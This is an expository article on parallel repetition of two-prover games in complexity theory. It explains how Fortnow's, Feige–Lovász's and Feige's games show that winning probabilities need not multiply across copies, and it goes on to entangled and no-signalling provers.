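# Counterexamples to parallel repetition in two-prover games

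## What is a two-prover game, and what does it mean to repeat it in parallel?

A two-prover game is a test that one party, the verifier, gives to two others, the provers. The provers work together to pass, but they cannot communicate once the test has begun. The verifier draws a pair of questions at random, sends one to each prover, and accepts or rejects their answers by a rule that everyone knows beforehand. Theoretical computer scientists use these games to study how a verifier with little computing power can check a claim by separately questioning two provers who both say it is true.

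In parallel repetition, the verifier sends the provers many independent copies of the questions at once and accepts only if they pass every copy. How much this strengthens a weak test depends on the game. For some games it helps far less than one would guess from the intuition that provers who bluff their way through one copy should rarely get through fifty.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. They compared the provers to two suspects who prepare a joint alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms. The suspects may plan whatever they like beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither hears what the interrogator asks the other.

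Suppose the suspects' alibi is a dinner with three guests. They say each guest wore either red or white and no two wore the same colour, which is impossible with three guests and only two colours. The interrogator asks each suspect what colour one guest wore. Half the time, he picks one guest at random and asks both suspects about that guest, and their answers must match. The other half, he picks two different guests at random and asks each suspect about one of them, and their answers must differ.

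The suspects' best plan is to memorise the same list, say red for the first guest, white for the second and red for the third. They then fail only if the interrogator asks one of them about the first guest and the other about the third. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so they succeed with probability 5/6. No other plan does better. If they memorise different lists, they disagree about some guest, and the interrogator asks them both about that guest with probability 1/6. If they memorise the same list, two guests on it share a colour, and he asks about those two with probability 1/6.

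Rehearsal is enough to beat any test that some single story satisfies. The interrogator has a chance here only because no pair of lists gets every possible question right. (With three guests he could of course spot the falsehood without asking anything. The method is meant for claims too large for the verifier to examine directly.)

The dinner is the smallest case of the odd cycle game. Raz's *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* describes this game for a ring with any odd number m of nodes. The provers claim that the ring can be coloured with two colours so that no two neighbours match. The same argument about lists shows that their best chance of passing is 1 − 1/(2m), so the false claim is harder to catch with one pair of questions when the ring is longer.

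### The formal game and its value

By convention the provers are Alice and Bob. A two-prover game G consists of:

- two finite sets of questions, X for Alice and Y for Bob;
- two finite sets of answers, A for Alice and B for Bob;
- a probability distribution P on pairs (x, y), from which the verifier draws the questions;
- an acceptance rule V(x, y, a, b), which equals 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if not.

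Alice and Bob know all of this. The only thing each of them lacks is the other's question. A strategy is a pair of functions that they agree on in advance: f turns Alice's question into her answer, and g turns Bob's question into his. The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance that any strategy reaches:

val(G) = max over f, g of Pr[V(x, y, f(x), g(y)) = 1],

where the verifier draws (x, y) from P. The letter v stands for this number. In the dinner game X and Y are both {1, 2, 3}, A and B are both {red, white}, each prover has 2³ = 8 possible lists, and v = 5/6 is the maximum over 64 strategies.

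A second small game is CHSH, named after the initials of the four physicists who devised it. Rao (2010) uses it as an example in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*. The verifier sends Alice a random bit x and Bob a random bit y. Alice answers with a bit f(x) and Bob with a bit g(y), and they win if f(x)+g(y) modulo 2 equals x AND y. Answering 0 every time wins on three of the four question pairs. To win on all four, they would need f(0)+g(0), f(0)+g(1) and f(1)+g(0) to be even and f(1)+g(1) to be odd, which would make the total of the four sums odd. But each of the four answers appears twice in that total, so it must be even. The value v is therefore 3/4.

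Alice and Bob might also decide their answers with coins. Let them share a random string r that is independent of the questions. For each fixed r they play an ordinary strategy, which wins with probability at most v, and so

Pr[win] = average over r of Pr[win given r] ≤ max over r of Pr[win given r] ≤ v.

Holenstein gives this argument in *Parallel Repetition* and points out that private coins are a special case, since the provers can get them from shared ones. We can therefore always assume that the provers use fixed functions. The string r must be independent of the questions, because a string that gave Alice information about Bob's question would amount to communication. The argument does not cover entangled quantum particles. Rao notes that provers who share them can win the CHSH game with probability close to 0.85. Here v always means the value for provers without entanglement.

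The answer size s, which appears in most known bounds on repeated games, is the number of possible answer pairs, |A| times |B|. The answer length is log s, with logarithms to base 2. In the dinner game, s = 4 and the answer length is 2 bits. Notation varies between papers. Raz writes s for the answer length plus one, Rao writes c for the answer length, and some papers write ω(G) for the value and ω*(G) for the value that entangled provers can reach.

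### Where the games come from, and why a small value matters

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted cryptography that did not depend on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. They started from the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power about some claim. They added a second prover and relied on keeping the two physically separated rather than on a hardness assumption. In one of their examples, a bank customer proves her identity with two cards instead of one, at a machine that stops the cards from communicating once she has inserted them.

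Separating the provers also lets the verifier check much more. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved in *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols* that two provers can convince a fast verifier of exactly the claims in the class non-deterministic exponential time. Written proofs of these claims may be exponentially long, far too long for the verifier to read.

When such a proof takes a single round of questions and answers, each claim defines one game. The verifier's random choices determine the distribution P, and its final check is the rule V. If the claim is true, the game's value should be 1 or close to it. Ben-Or and colleagues showed how to convert any two-prover proof into one whose verifier always accepts true claims. If the claim is false, the value is the highest probability with which two dishonest provers can get it accepted, which is the proof's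 soundness error.

An error of 5/6 is too large to be of much use, and so is 1/3, the maximum the original definition allows. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, uses a much stricter definition, in which the error must be exponentially small in the length of the claim.

A second reason to want a small value is that it helps show that some optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Raz explains that, for a certain kind of game with short answers, telling value 1 from value at most 0.9 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Repeating the game widens this gap. A game of value 1 keeps value 1 however often the verifier repeats it, while enough repetitions bring a value of at most 0.9 below any positive constant. Some of the central results on the limits of approximation,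 including Håstad's on satisfying as many logical clauses or linear equations as possible, start from that wider gap.

### Three ways to ask n times

One way to repeat the game is in sequence. The verifier sends the first pair of questions, waits for both answers, sends the second pair, and so on for n rounds, accepting only if the provers win every round. The provers' best chance of passing is exactly v^n. In round i they remember their earlier questions and answers, but the verifier draws the new pair of questions independently of these. For any fixed history of earlier rounds, the provers are therefore playing an ordinary strategy for G, which wins with probability at most v. Multiplying over the rounds gives an upper bound of v^n, and the provers reach it by playing the best strategy for G in every round.

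Repeating the game sequentially takes n rounds of messages, so the result is no longer a one-round game. It therefore can't be used for the approximation results above, which need one round and two provers, and it is inconvenient when messages are slow.

The verifier could instead use a single round with n separate pairs of provers, giving each pair one copy of the game. Each prover sees only one question and the copies are independent, so the best chance that all n pairs pass is again v^n. But the verifier now needs 2n provers and must keep them all from talking to each other.

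*Parallel Repetition of Entangled Games* (Kempe and Vidick, 2018) describes parallel repetition as an attempt to avoid adding either rounds or players. In the n-fold parallel repetition G^n, the verifier draws n question pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) independently from P and sends all the x's to Alice and all the y's to Bob. Each player sees all n of their own questions and returns n answers. The verifier accepts only if the rule V accepts (xᵢ, yᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ) for every i. Each of the n copies of G is called a coordinate. G^n is itself a two-prover game, with larger sets of questions and answers, so it has a value, val(G^n).

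Parallel repetition is like taking the n fresh pairs and putting all the Alices in one room and all the Bobs in another. The Alices can now confer with each other, and so can the Bobs, but there is still no communication between the two rooms.

The verifier draws and judges each coordinate separately, but the provers don't have to answer them separately. In an independent strategy, each prover answers each coordinate using only their question in that coordinate. In a correlated strategy, at least one prover's answer in some coordinate depends on their question in another. Correlated strategies far outnumber independent ones. In two copies of the dinner game, each prover can receive 9 question pairs and give 4 answer pairs, so there are 4⁹ × 4⁹ strategies, about 69 billion. Only 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them are independent.

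### Two elementary bounds

For every game G and every n,

v^n ≤ val(G^n) ≤ v.

For the lower bound, Alice and Bob use their best strategy for G independently in each coordinate. The verifier draws the coordinates independently, so the players win all n with probability v^n.

The upper bound holds because Alice and Bob can use the best strategy for G^n to play a single copy of G. Before the game starts, they use shared randomness to draw n − 1 question pairs independently from P. When Alice receives x and Bob receives y, they put these questions in the first coordinate and fill the other coordinates with their halves of the drawn pairs. Their questions then have the same distribution as in G^n. They apply the strategy for G^n and send back only their first answers, so they win G whenever the strategy would have won coordinate 1 of G^n. Shared randomness cannot raise the probability of winning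 G above v, so the strategy wins coordinate 1 with probability at most v. Winning G^n requires winning every coordinate, so the strategy wins G^n with probability at most v as well.

Adding another copy never makes the test easier to pass. Provers playing n copies can invent one extra question pair and use a strategy for n+1 copies, so val(G^(n+1)) ≤ val(G^n). They can also treat the first m coordinates and the last n as separate games, so val(G^(m+n)) ≥ val(G^m) × val(G^n). Therefore, if val(G²) = w, repeating the best two-copy strategy k times shows that val(G^(2k)) is at least w^k.

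Some games meet the lower bound exactly. In a guessing game from *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games*, the referee in effect has two hidden coins, and Alice and Bob win if the parity of their two answers matches the parity of the coins. They receive no questions to base their answers on, so any strategy wins with probability 1/2. In n copies they must match n hidden random bits, which they do with probability exactly 1/2^n.

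For most games, the two bounds can be far apart. For ten copies of the dinner game, they are about 0.16 and 0.83. Researchers at first expected val(G^n) to equal the lower bound v^n for every game, as the value does when the copies are played sequentially or when a new pair of provers plays each copy.

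## Why was the error expected to shrink exponentially, and what refuted that?

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1988) relied on this expectation in two incorrect proofs in the first version of *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They used parallel repetition to shrink the error, aiming to show that multi-prover proofs need very few rounds of questions, and assumed that the copies would behave independently. Within a year Fortnow had published a game with one-bit questions and one-bit answers in which the copies do not behave independently.

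### The claims of 1988

The first claim was that two provers can prove in a single round anything that one prover can prove in a long conversation with the verifier. The second was that three provers can prove in two rounds anything that any number of provers can prove in any number of rounds. (The verifier's limited computing time still caps both numbers.)

To prove this, they needed to reduce the error of certain short protocols without adding rounds. Sequential repetition would have added rounds, so parallel repetition was the remaining option.

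Babai and Moran had already shown that parallel runs reduce the error when there is only one prover. Fortnow and his co-authors assumed that the same would hold for several provers that could not communicate with each other.

With one prover, it is easy to see why the chances multiply, at least for a protocol with a single round. Suppose the prover receives a question x and gives an answer a. Let p(x, a) be the probability that the verifier accepts, given that the verifier may have made some coin tosses the prover can't see. In two parallel copies the prover sees both x₁ and x₂ before answering. Once the questions and answers are fixed, only the verifier's hidden coins are left, and the coins in copy 1 are independent of the coins in copy 2. The prover therefore passes both copies with probability

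p(x₁, a₁) × p(x₂, a₂).

The prover maximises this product by maximising each factor. The best choice of a₁ depends only on x₁, so seeing x₂ doesn't help. Averaging over the questions gives exactly v², where v is the prover's best chance of success in one copy.

This argument fails when there is a second prover. Even when both of Alice's questions and both of her answers are fixed, Bob's questions are still unknown, and his answer in copy 1 can depend on his question in copy 2. Each of the verifier's two decisions can therefore depend on both of Bob's questions, so the decisions need not be independent, and the probability that both are to accept need not equal the product of the separate probabilities.

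### The step that fails

The argument for v² with two provers is that the verifier draws the two question pairs independently, and the provers win each copy with probability at most v, whatever strategy they use. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the provers would win both copies with probability at most v × v.

The statements about the questions and about each single copy are true. The mistake is to treat winning copy 1 and winning copy 2 as independent events. Independent questions guarantee independent events only if each event depends on the questions of its own copy. In G², the provers win copy 1 if

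V(x₁, y₁, f₁(x₁, x₂), g₁(y₁, y₂)) = 1,

where f₁ and g₁ are the functions that give Alice's and Bob's first answers. All four questions appear in this condition. They also all appear in the condition for copy 2.

What is true of any two events is that

Pr[win both] = Pr[win copy 1] × Pr[win copy 2, given a win in copy 1].

The first factor is at most v. The second factor can be larger than v, because some questions in copy 2 may be more likely when the provers have won copy 1. This can't happen in sequential repetition.

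None of this shows that provers can actually gain anything from the dependence. For that we need an example.

### Fortnow's game

Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, gave one. The verifier tosses two fair coins independently to get bits x and y, and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. They win if

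(x OR a) ≠ (y OR b),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Call x OR a Alice's final bit and y OR b Bob's final bit. The provers win when their final bits differ. A prover who receives a 1 has a final bit of 1 whatever they answer. A prover who receives a 0 can choose their final bit, since it equals their answer. There are four equally likely cases:

- If both questions are 1, both final bits are 1 and the provers lose.
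- If Alice receives 0 and Bob receives 1, Alice must answer 0.
- If Alice receives 1 and Bob receives 0, Bob must answer 0.
- If both questions are 0, exactly one of them must answer 1.

The game is hard because a prover holding a 0 doesn't know what the other prover holds. Answering 0 is right if the other prover has a 1, but if both have 0, one of them has to answer 1.

Only the answers to question 0 matter, so there are four strategies to check. If both provers answer 0, they win in the two cases where the questions differ. If Alice answers 0 and Bob answers 1, they win when both questions are 0 and when only Bob's is 1. By symmetry, they also win in two cases if Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0. If both answer 1, they never win. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and if the winning probabilities of separate copies multiplied, the value of two copies would be 1/4.

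### Swapping the questions

In two copies, Alice receives x₁ and x₂, and Bob receives y₁ and y₂. Let each prover answer each copy with their question from the other copy:

a₁ = x₂, a₂ = x₁, b₁ = y₂, b₂ = y₁.

Alice's final bit is then x₁ OR x₂ in copy 1 and x₂ OR x₁ in copy 2, which are equal. Bob's final bit is y₁ OR y₂ in both copies. The two copies therefore have the same winning condition, so the provers either win both or lose both.

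Alice and Bob win when exactly one of them receives two 0s. Alice receives two 0s and Bob does not with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and the reverse is equally likely, so they win with probability 3/8, which is 1.5 times 1/4.

The table below shows this for all 16 equally likely combinations of questions. The entry 01 means that a prover received 0 in copy 1 and 1 in copy 2. For comparison, the table also shows when the provers win both copies with the independent strategy of always answering 0.

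| | Bob 00 | Bob 01 | Bob 10 | Bob 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice 00** | neither wins | swapping wins | swapping wins | both win |
| **Alice 01** | swapping wins | neither wins | always-0 wins | neither wins |
| **Alice 10** | swapping wins | always-0 wins | neither wins | neither wins |
| **Alice 11** | both win | neither wins | neither wins | neither wins |

Swapping wins on six combinations, and always answering 0 wins on four. Swapping loses two of those four but wins four others.

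Swapping lowers the provers' chance of winning each copy from 1/2 to 3/8. In copy 1, for example, x₂ and y₂ are two coin tosses independent of the questions, so the provers do no better than if they answered at random. If they always answer 0, they win one copy on average, but half the time they win exactly one, which does not win G². If they swap, they win only 3/4 of a copy on average, but they always win both copies or neither.

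All four bits are independent, so Alice also learns nothing about Bob's questions. The provers gain without communicating or learning about each other's questions from the verifier.

Fortnow's thesis gives a slightly different form of the strategy. Each prover answers 0 in both copies if both of their questions are 0, and 1 in both copies otherwise. These answers sometimes differ from the ones swapping gives, but the final bits are the same, so the provers win on the same six combinations. Holenstein describes the swapping version for a close variant of the game.

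No strategy for two copies does better than 3/8. A question pair in a single copy is winnable if it is not (1, 1), and the check above showed that any strategy for one copy wins on at most two of the three winnable pairs. In any strategy for two copies, once the question pair in copy 2 is fixed, Alice's first answer depends only on x₁ and Bob's only on y₁. The provers are then playing an ordinary strategy in copy 1, so they win it on at most two question pairs. They can win both copies only if the fixed pair is winnable, which leaves at most 3 × 2 = 6 combinations out of 16. So val(G²) = 3/8, which lies strictly between the two elementary bounds of 1/4 and 1/2.

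### More than two copies

The provers can keep some of this advantage as the number of copies grows. In three copies, each prover can answer 0 everywhere if all three of its questions are 0, and 1 everywhere otherwise. They then win with probability 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/32, about 0.22, compared with 0.125 if they play the copies independently. If they instead swap within pairs of copies, they win all 2k copies with probability (3/8)^k. For 20 copies that is about 1 in 18,000, compared with about 1 in a million if they play independently.

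Each added copy still helps the verifier. Fortnow notes that the provers can't win n copies with probability above (3/4)^n, since they lose if any copy has the questions (1, 1). The counting argument above tightens this bound slightly, to 2/3 × (3/4)^n, because for each choice of winnable question pairs in the other n − 1 copies, the provers win the remaining copy on at most two pairs.

Suppose the verifier wants the provers' chance of passing to be at most one in a million. If the chances multiplied, as was wrongly assumed, 20 copies would be enough. But the pairing strategy lets the provers exceed that chance even with 28 copies. The upper bound shows that 47 are enough.

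The game refutes the prediction that val(G^n) equals v^n, but not the weaker prediction that the value falls exponentially at some rate. Fortnow wrote in his thesis that he could neither find a game whose value failed to fall exponentially nor prove that the value always does.

His example is also a little odd, since its value is guaranteed to fall only because of a question pair that nobody can win. Feige and Lovász later considered the game without that pair, and Feige built a game whose value is the same for two copies as for one.

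### What the authors withdrew and what they kept

In his thesis, Fortnow wrote that the two claims from 1988 "remain unproven because of this faulty assumption". Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1990) published a two-page correction, *Errata for On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, in the proceedings of the same conference series. In the 1994 journal version, Fortnow and colleagues called the independence assumption "fallacious" and reprinted the counterexample.

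They withdrew the proofs, but nobody had shown that the claims were false. Fortnow conjectured in the thesis that both were true but that proving them would need new techniques, and he was right. Cai, Lipton and Condon (1989) took the first step in *On Bounded Round Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems*. They showed that two provers can prove in a bounded number of rounds anything that one prover can prove in an unbounded number, with an error as small as any chosen constant. Their proof showed that running one particular one-round protocol many times in parallel significantly reduces its error.

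Over the next few years, Cai, Condon, Lipton, Lapidot, Shamir, Feige and Lovász showed between them that two provers can prove every claim in non-deterministic exponential time in a single round, with exponentially small error. This is stronger than either claim of 1988, because multi-prover proofs can't go beyond that class with any number of provers and rounds. According to Fortnow and colleagues, these results depend on special properties of the protocol that Babai, Fortnow and Lund designed, and don't give a general way to compress multi-prover protocols.

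The results kept in the 1994 version include a limit on which claims can have multi-prover proofs. The limit follows from another result, that a verifier with several provers can check exactly the same claims as a verifier with an oracle, a fixed table of answers that nobody can change once the verifier starts asking. The authors also constructed a hypothetical setting in which some fairly simple claims have no multi-prover proof, so certain standard techniques cannot prove that such claims always have one.

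The proof that provers can simulate an oracle avoids the 1988 mistake. The verifier puts the provers in a random order, sends each oracle question to a new group of them, and rejects if the group doesn't agree. Each prover sees at most one question per run, so it can't base its answer on a second question. To reduce the error further, the verifier repeats the whole protocol in sequence. The method needs many provers and extra rounds.

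Later writers describe the original mistake differently. Holenstein, citing the 1994 paper, writes that researchers "first conjectured" that the provers' chance of winning n copies is at most v^n. Lecture notes for *CSE 533*, a University of Washington course on the hardness of approximation, credit the three authors with proposing repetition in 1988 to lower a game's value.

The authors say they "assumed" independence while proving something else. "Assumption" is more accurate than "conjecture", because the conjecture in Fortnow's thesis is about the number of rounds and does not predict that n copies have value v^n. They did not need the value to be v^n, since a slower exponential fall would also bring the protocol's error below the strict bound they were using, though with more copies.

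The first open question listed at the end of the 1994 paper was whether the error must be exponentially small in the number of parallel runs. In 1998, Raz proved that for one-round games with two provers, if the value v of one copy is below 1, the value of n copies falls exponentially in n. The rate in his bound depends on the length of the answers as well as on v.

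## Can two repetitions leave the value unchanged?

Yes. The value of two copies always lies between v² and v, and in the examples so far it has been strictly between them. Two copies of Fortnow's game have value 3/8, between 1/4 and 1/2. Kempe and Regev (2009), in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*, give the value of two copies of CHSH as 5/8, between 9/16 and 3/4. But there are also games with val(G²) = val(G). In these games, a verifier who asks two copies at once catches bluffing provers no more often than one who asks a single copy. (This is trivially true if the value is 0 or 1, so the interesting cases have a value in between.)

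The provers' chance of winning both copies is their chance of winning copy 1, which is at most v, times their chance of winning copy 2 given a win in copy 1. For this product to equal v, they must win copy 1 with probability v and win copy 2 whenever they win copy 1. The same holds with the copies exchanged, so they always win both copies or neither.

In Fortnow's game, swapping the questions links the two copies in this way, but it lowers the provers' chance of winning each copy from 1/2 to 3/8. A small change to the game prevents this drop.

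### The Feige–Lovász game

Feige and Lovász (1992) considered Fortnow's game without the question pair (1, 1), which the provers can't win. Holenstein gives proofs for this version. The verifier draws (x, y) from the three pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), each with probability 1/3. As before, Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b, and they win if (x OR a) ≠ (y OR b). Only their answers to question 0 matter, which leaves four strategies:

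| Answers to question 0 | Questions (0, 0) | Questions (0, 1) | Questions (1, 0) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 0, Bob 0 | lose | win | win | 2/3 |
| Alice 0, Bob 1 | win | win | lose | 2/3 |
| Alice 1, Bob 0 | win | lose | win | 2/3 |
| Alice 1, Bob 1 | lose | lose | lose | 0 |

The value is therefore 2/3, and provers who play two copies independently win both with probability at most 4/9.

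Now suppose each prover answers each copy with their question from the other copy, as in Fortnow's game. In copy 1, Alice answers x₂ and Bob answers y₂, so the question pair in copy 2 determines which row of the table they play in copy 1. For example, if (x₂, y₂) is (0, 1), they play the row "Alice 0, Bob 1". The verifier never asks (1, 1), the only pair that would select the bottom row. The other three rows each win with probability 2/3, so the provers win copy 1 with probability 2/3 whatever the questions in copy 2 are.

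They also win copy 2 whenever they win copy 1, because swapping again gives both copies the same winning condition. The provers therefore win both copies with probability 2/3. No strategy can do better, because the value of two copies is never above the value of one. Hence

val(G²) = val(G) = 2/3.

If the provers swap, they win both copies on six of the nine equally likely combinations of questions and neither copy on the other three. If they always answer 0 instead, they win both copies on four combinations, exactly one copy on four, and neither on one. Both strategies win 4/3 copies on average. Swapping leaves the chance of winning each copy the same, but the provers never win one copy and lose the other.

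### Why Fortnow's game has the value 3/8

The Feige–Lovász game also explains the numbers in Fortnow's. In Fortnow's game, each copy avoids the pair (1, 1) with probability 3/4. If it does, the other three pairs are equally likely, so the provers are playing the Feige–Lovász game. If it doesn't, they lose. For one copy this gives

3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2,

and for two copies

(3/4)² × 2/3 = 9/16 × 2/3 = 3/8.

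The factor 2/3 is the same in both lines, so the second copy doesn't help the verifier on winnable question pairs. The value of Fortnow's game falls from 1/2 to 3/8 only because the verifier has a second chance to draw a question pair that the players can't win.

### Feige's game

In the Feige–Lovász game the two provers' questions are correlated. If Alice receives 1, she knows that Bob has received 0, and swapping works without loss because x₂ and y₂ are never both 1. The value can also stay the same when the questions are independent, as in a game that Feige had already described in 1991 in *On the Success Probability of the Two Provers in One-Round Proof Systems*.

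The verifier tosses two fair coins to get bits x and y, and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Each prover must name one of the two provers and a bit, so the possible answers are "Alice, 0", "Alice, 1", "Bob, 0" and "Bob, 1". They win if they both name the same prover and give the bit that prover received. If x = 0 and y = 1, for example, they win if both say "Alice, 0" or both say "Bob, 1".

Feige called the game "non-interactive agreement", according to *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013). To win, both provers must name the same prover and correctly state that prover's bit, which the other prover has to guess. *Guess Your Neighbor's Input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent form with three answers (0, 1 or pass), where each prover either guesses the other's bit or passes. They win if exactly one of them passes and the other guesses correctly. Passing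 replaces naming oneself, since a prover who names themselves has no reason to give the wrong bit.

The provers can win with probability 1/2 by always naming Alice. Alice gives her own bit and Bob always says "Alice, 0", which is right half the time.

To see that no strategy does better, look first only at which prover each of them names.

- Suppose neither prover's choice of name depends on their question. If the names differ, they never win. If both always name Alice, Bob must give the bit x, but his answer depends only on y. Since x is an independent coin toss, he is right with probability 1/2. The same goes for Alice's guess if both always name Bob.
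- Suppose Alice names herself on one question and Bob on the other. For any given y, Bob names one particular prover, and Alice names the same prover for exactly one of the two values of x. The names therefore match with probability 1/2, and the provers can't win when they don't match. The same argument applies if Bob's choice of name depends on his question.

So the value is 1/2, and independent play wins two copies with probability at most 1/4.

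In two copies, Feige's strategy is for the provers to name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2. Alice uses her question from copy 1 in both answers, and Bob uses his question from copy 2 in both answers:

- Alice answers "Alice, x₁" in copy 1 and "Bob, x₁" in copy 2.
- Bob answers "Alice, y₂" in copy 1 and "Bob, y₂" in copy 2.

In copy 1, Alice's answer is true, and Bob's matches it if y₂ = x₁. In copy 2, Bob's answer is true, and Alice's matches it if x₁ = y₂. These are the same condition. The strategy ignores x₂ and y₁, so there are only four cases, each with probability 1/4:

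| x₁ | y₂ | Alice's two answers | Bob's two answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Alice, 0", "Bob, 0" | "Alice, 0", "Bob, 0" | win both copies |
| 0 | 1 | "Alice, 0", "Bob, 0" | "Alice, 1", "Bob, 1" | lose both copies |
| 1 | 0 | "Alice, 1", "Bob, 1" | "Alice, 0", "Bob, 0" | lose both copies |
| 1 | 1 | "Alice, 1", "Bob, 1" | "Alice, 1", "Bob, 1" | win both copies |

The provers win both copies with probability 1/2. The value of two copies can't exceed the value of one, so

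val(G²) = val(G) = 1/2.

Each copy still requires a guess that is right only half the time. But Bob guesses that x₁ equals y₂, and Alice guesses that y₂ equals x₁, so both guesses are right exactly when x₁ = y₂. Neither player learns anything about the other's questions or knows whether they have won.

Feige's game is a free game, meaning that the two questions are independent, and every question pair has some pair of answers that wins. Two repetitions can therefore leave the value unchanged even in a game with both properties.

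### What Feige also proved, and what his game rules out

Besides presenting the game, Feige's 1991 paper proves an upper bound on the provers' chance of winning n parallel copies, according to Holenstein.

For several years, such bounds covered only some kinds of game. *The Parallel Repetition Conjecture for Trees is True* (1995) credits Feige and Lovász with the conjecture that the error always falls exponentially in the number of copies. Until then, according to the paper, researchers had proved this only for games with independent questions, which include Feige's game. The paper proved it for games whose question graph is a tree. This graph joins a question for Alice to a question for Bob if the two can be asked together. The Feige–Lovász game is one of these, because its three question pairs form a single path: Bob's 1, Alice's 0, Bob's 0, Alice's 1. So neither game contradicts the conjecture,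 and both values eventually fall.

What the two games do rule out is one simple way of proving the conjecture. Suppose that for every game G with value below 1 we could find a number val′(G), also below 1, such that playing G alongside any other game H multiplies the value of H by at most val′(G):

val(G ⊗ H) ≤ val′(G) × val(H),

where G ⊗ H is the game in which the verifier asks one copy of G and one of H at the same time. Adding copies of G one at a time would then show that n copies have value at most val′(G)ⁿ, which is an exponential fall. But if G and H are both Feige's game, the inequality becomes

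1/2 ≤ val′(G) × 1/2,

so val′(G) must be at least 1. The Feige–Lovász game gives the same result with 2/3 in place of 1/2.

*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* suggests that Feige's example may have discouraged people from looking for substitutes for the value that multiply under repetition. The paper uses one such substitute, which is never smaller than the value. For Feige's game, it falls from 1/√2 (about 0.71) for one copy to 1/2 for two copies, while the value stays the same.

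### Entangled and no-signalling provers

So far the provers have had only their own questions and a plan made in advance. They could also share entangled quantum particles, which can raise their chance of winning some games, such as CHSH.

No-signalling strategies form a still broader class and are often easier to study. A no-signalling strategy assigns a probability to every pair of answers for every pair of questions, subject only to the condition that the probabilities of each prover's own answers don't depend on the other prover's question. The provers can't use such a strategy to send each other messages, but it need not be physically possible. Holenstein describes an example by Popescu and Rohrlich that wins the CHSH game every time, which even entangled provers can't do. Alice's bit and Bob's bit are each a fair coin toss on their own, but their sum modulo 2 always equals x AND y.

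Everything that entangled provers can do is a no-signalling strategy, so, as Kempe and Regev note, for every game

value ≤ entangled value ≤ no-signalling value.

The entangled value lies between the classical and no-signalling values, so if those two are equal, it equals them too. This happens in the Feige–Lovász game. Take any no-signalling strategy for one copy. Let p be the probability that Alice answers 0 when she receives 0, and let q be the same probability for Bob. By the no-signalling condition, p does not depend on which bit Bob receives, and q does not depend on which bit Alice receives.

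- On questions (0, 1), they win only if Alice answers 0, which has probability p.
- On questions (1, 0), they win only if Bob answers 0, which has probability q.
- On questions (0, 0), they can win only if at least one of them answers 1, which has probability at most (1 − p) + (1 − q).

The three bounds add up to 2 whatever p and q are, so the provers win with probability at most 2/3.

A more direct argument also shows why the extra power is useless here. The outcome depends on both answers only when the questions are (0, 0), since on the other two question pairs one prover's answer has no effect. The provers can therefore use shared randomness to draw an answer pair beforehand, with the probabilities that the no-signalling strategy has on (0, 0). Each prover who receives 0 then answers with their half of that pair. This ordinary strategy wins exactly as often as the no-signalling one.

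No-signalling provers also can't win two copies with higher probability than one, because when playing one copy they could use shared randomness to generate the questions for a second. Their chance of winning two copies is therefore at most 2/3, which ordinary provers reach by swapping. So the Feige–Lovász game has value 2/3 for ordinary, entangled and no-signalling provers, in one copy and in two. Watrous had already proved in 2002 that entanglement doesn't help in either case.

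Feige's game behaves differently. In a single copy, no-signalling provers can win with probability 2/3 by doing one of three things, each with probability 1/3:

- both say "Alice, x";
- both say "Bob, y";
- each names the other prover and gives the wrong bit.

Alice then answers "Alice, x", "Bob, 0" and "Bob, 1" with probability 1/3 each, whatever Bob's question is. The same is true of Bob with the names exchanged, so neither player can use the strategy to send the other a message.

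Schmidt and colleagues prove that 2/3 is the most that no-signalling provers can reach. Write A(x, y) for the probability that the provers win by naming Alice when the questions are x and y, and B(x, y) for the probability that they win by naming Bob. Suppose Bob's question is y. To win by naming Alice he must say "Alice, 0" if x = 0 and "Alice, 1" if x = 1, and to win by naming himself he must say "Bob, y". These are three different answers, and the probabilities with which he gives them don't depend on x. Therefore

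A(0, y) + A(1, y) + B(x, y) ≤ 1

for either value of x. Adding this up over the four question pairs gives 2A + B ≤ 4, where A and B now stand for the totals over those pairs. The same argument from Alice's side gives A + 2B ≤ 4. Together these give A + B ≤ 8/3, and dividing by the four equally likely question pairs gives 2/3.

Entangled provers can't do as well as this, but they can do better than 1/2. Yuen conjectured in 2016 that entanglement gives no advantage in Feige's game, which seemed plausible because it gives none in several similar guessing games. Schmidt and colleagues found a strategy that wins with probability 9/16. The provers share two entangled particles, each with three possible states. Each prover uses their question to choose one of two measurements, whose three possible outcomes correspond to guessing 0, guessing 1 and passing. With the help of a computer, Schmidt and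 colleagues also proved that 9/16 is the maximum, by writing 9/16 minus the winning probability as a sum of terms that can't be negative.

The advantage comes from letting the provers choose who guesses. If Alice must always guess Bob's bit, entangled provers win with probability only 1/2, because Alice can't learn anything about Bob's question from her measurement. The same is true if Bob must always guess.

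The advantage disappears when the verifier plays two copies in parallel. Schmidt and colleagues prove that even no-signalling provers win both copies with probability at most 1/2. For two copies, a short counting argument proves this bound. It sorts the wins by the names on which the provers agree, where AB means they name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2, and adds up the winning probabilities over all 16 combinations of questions.

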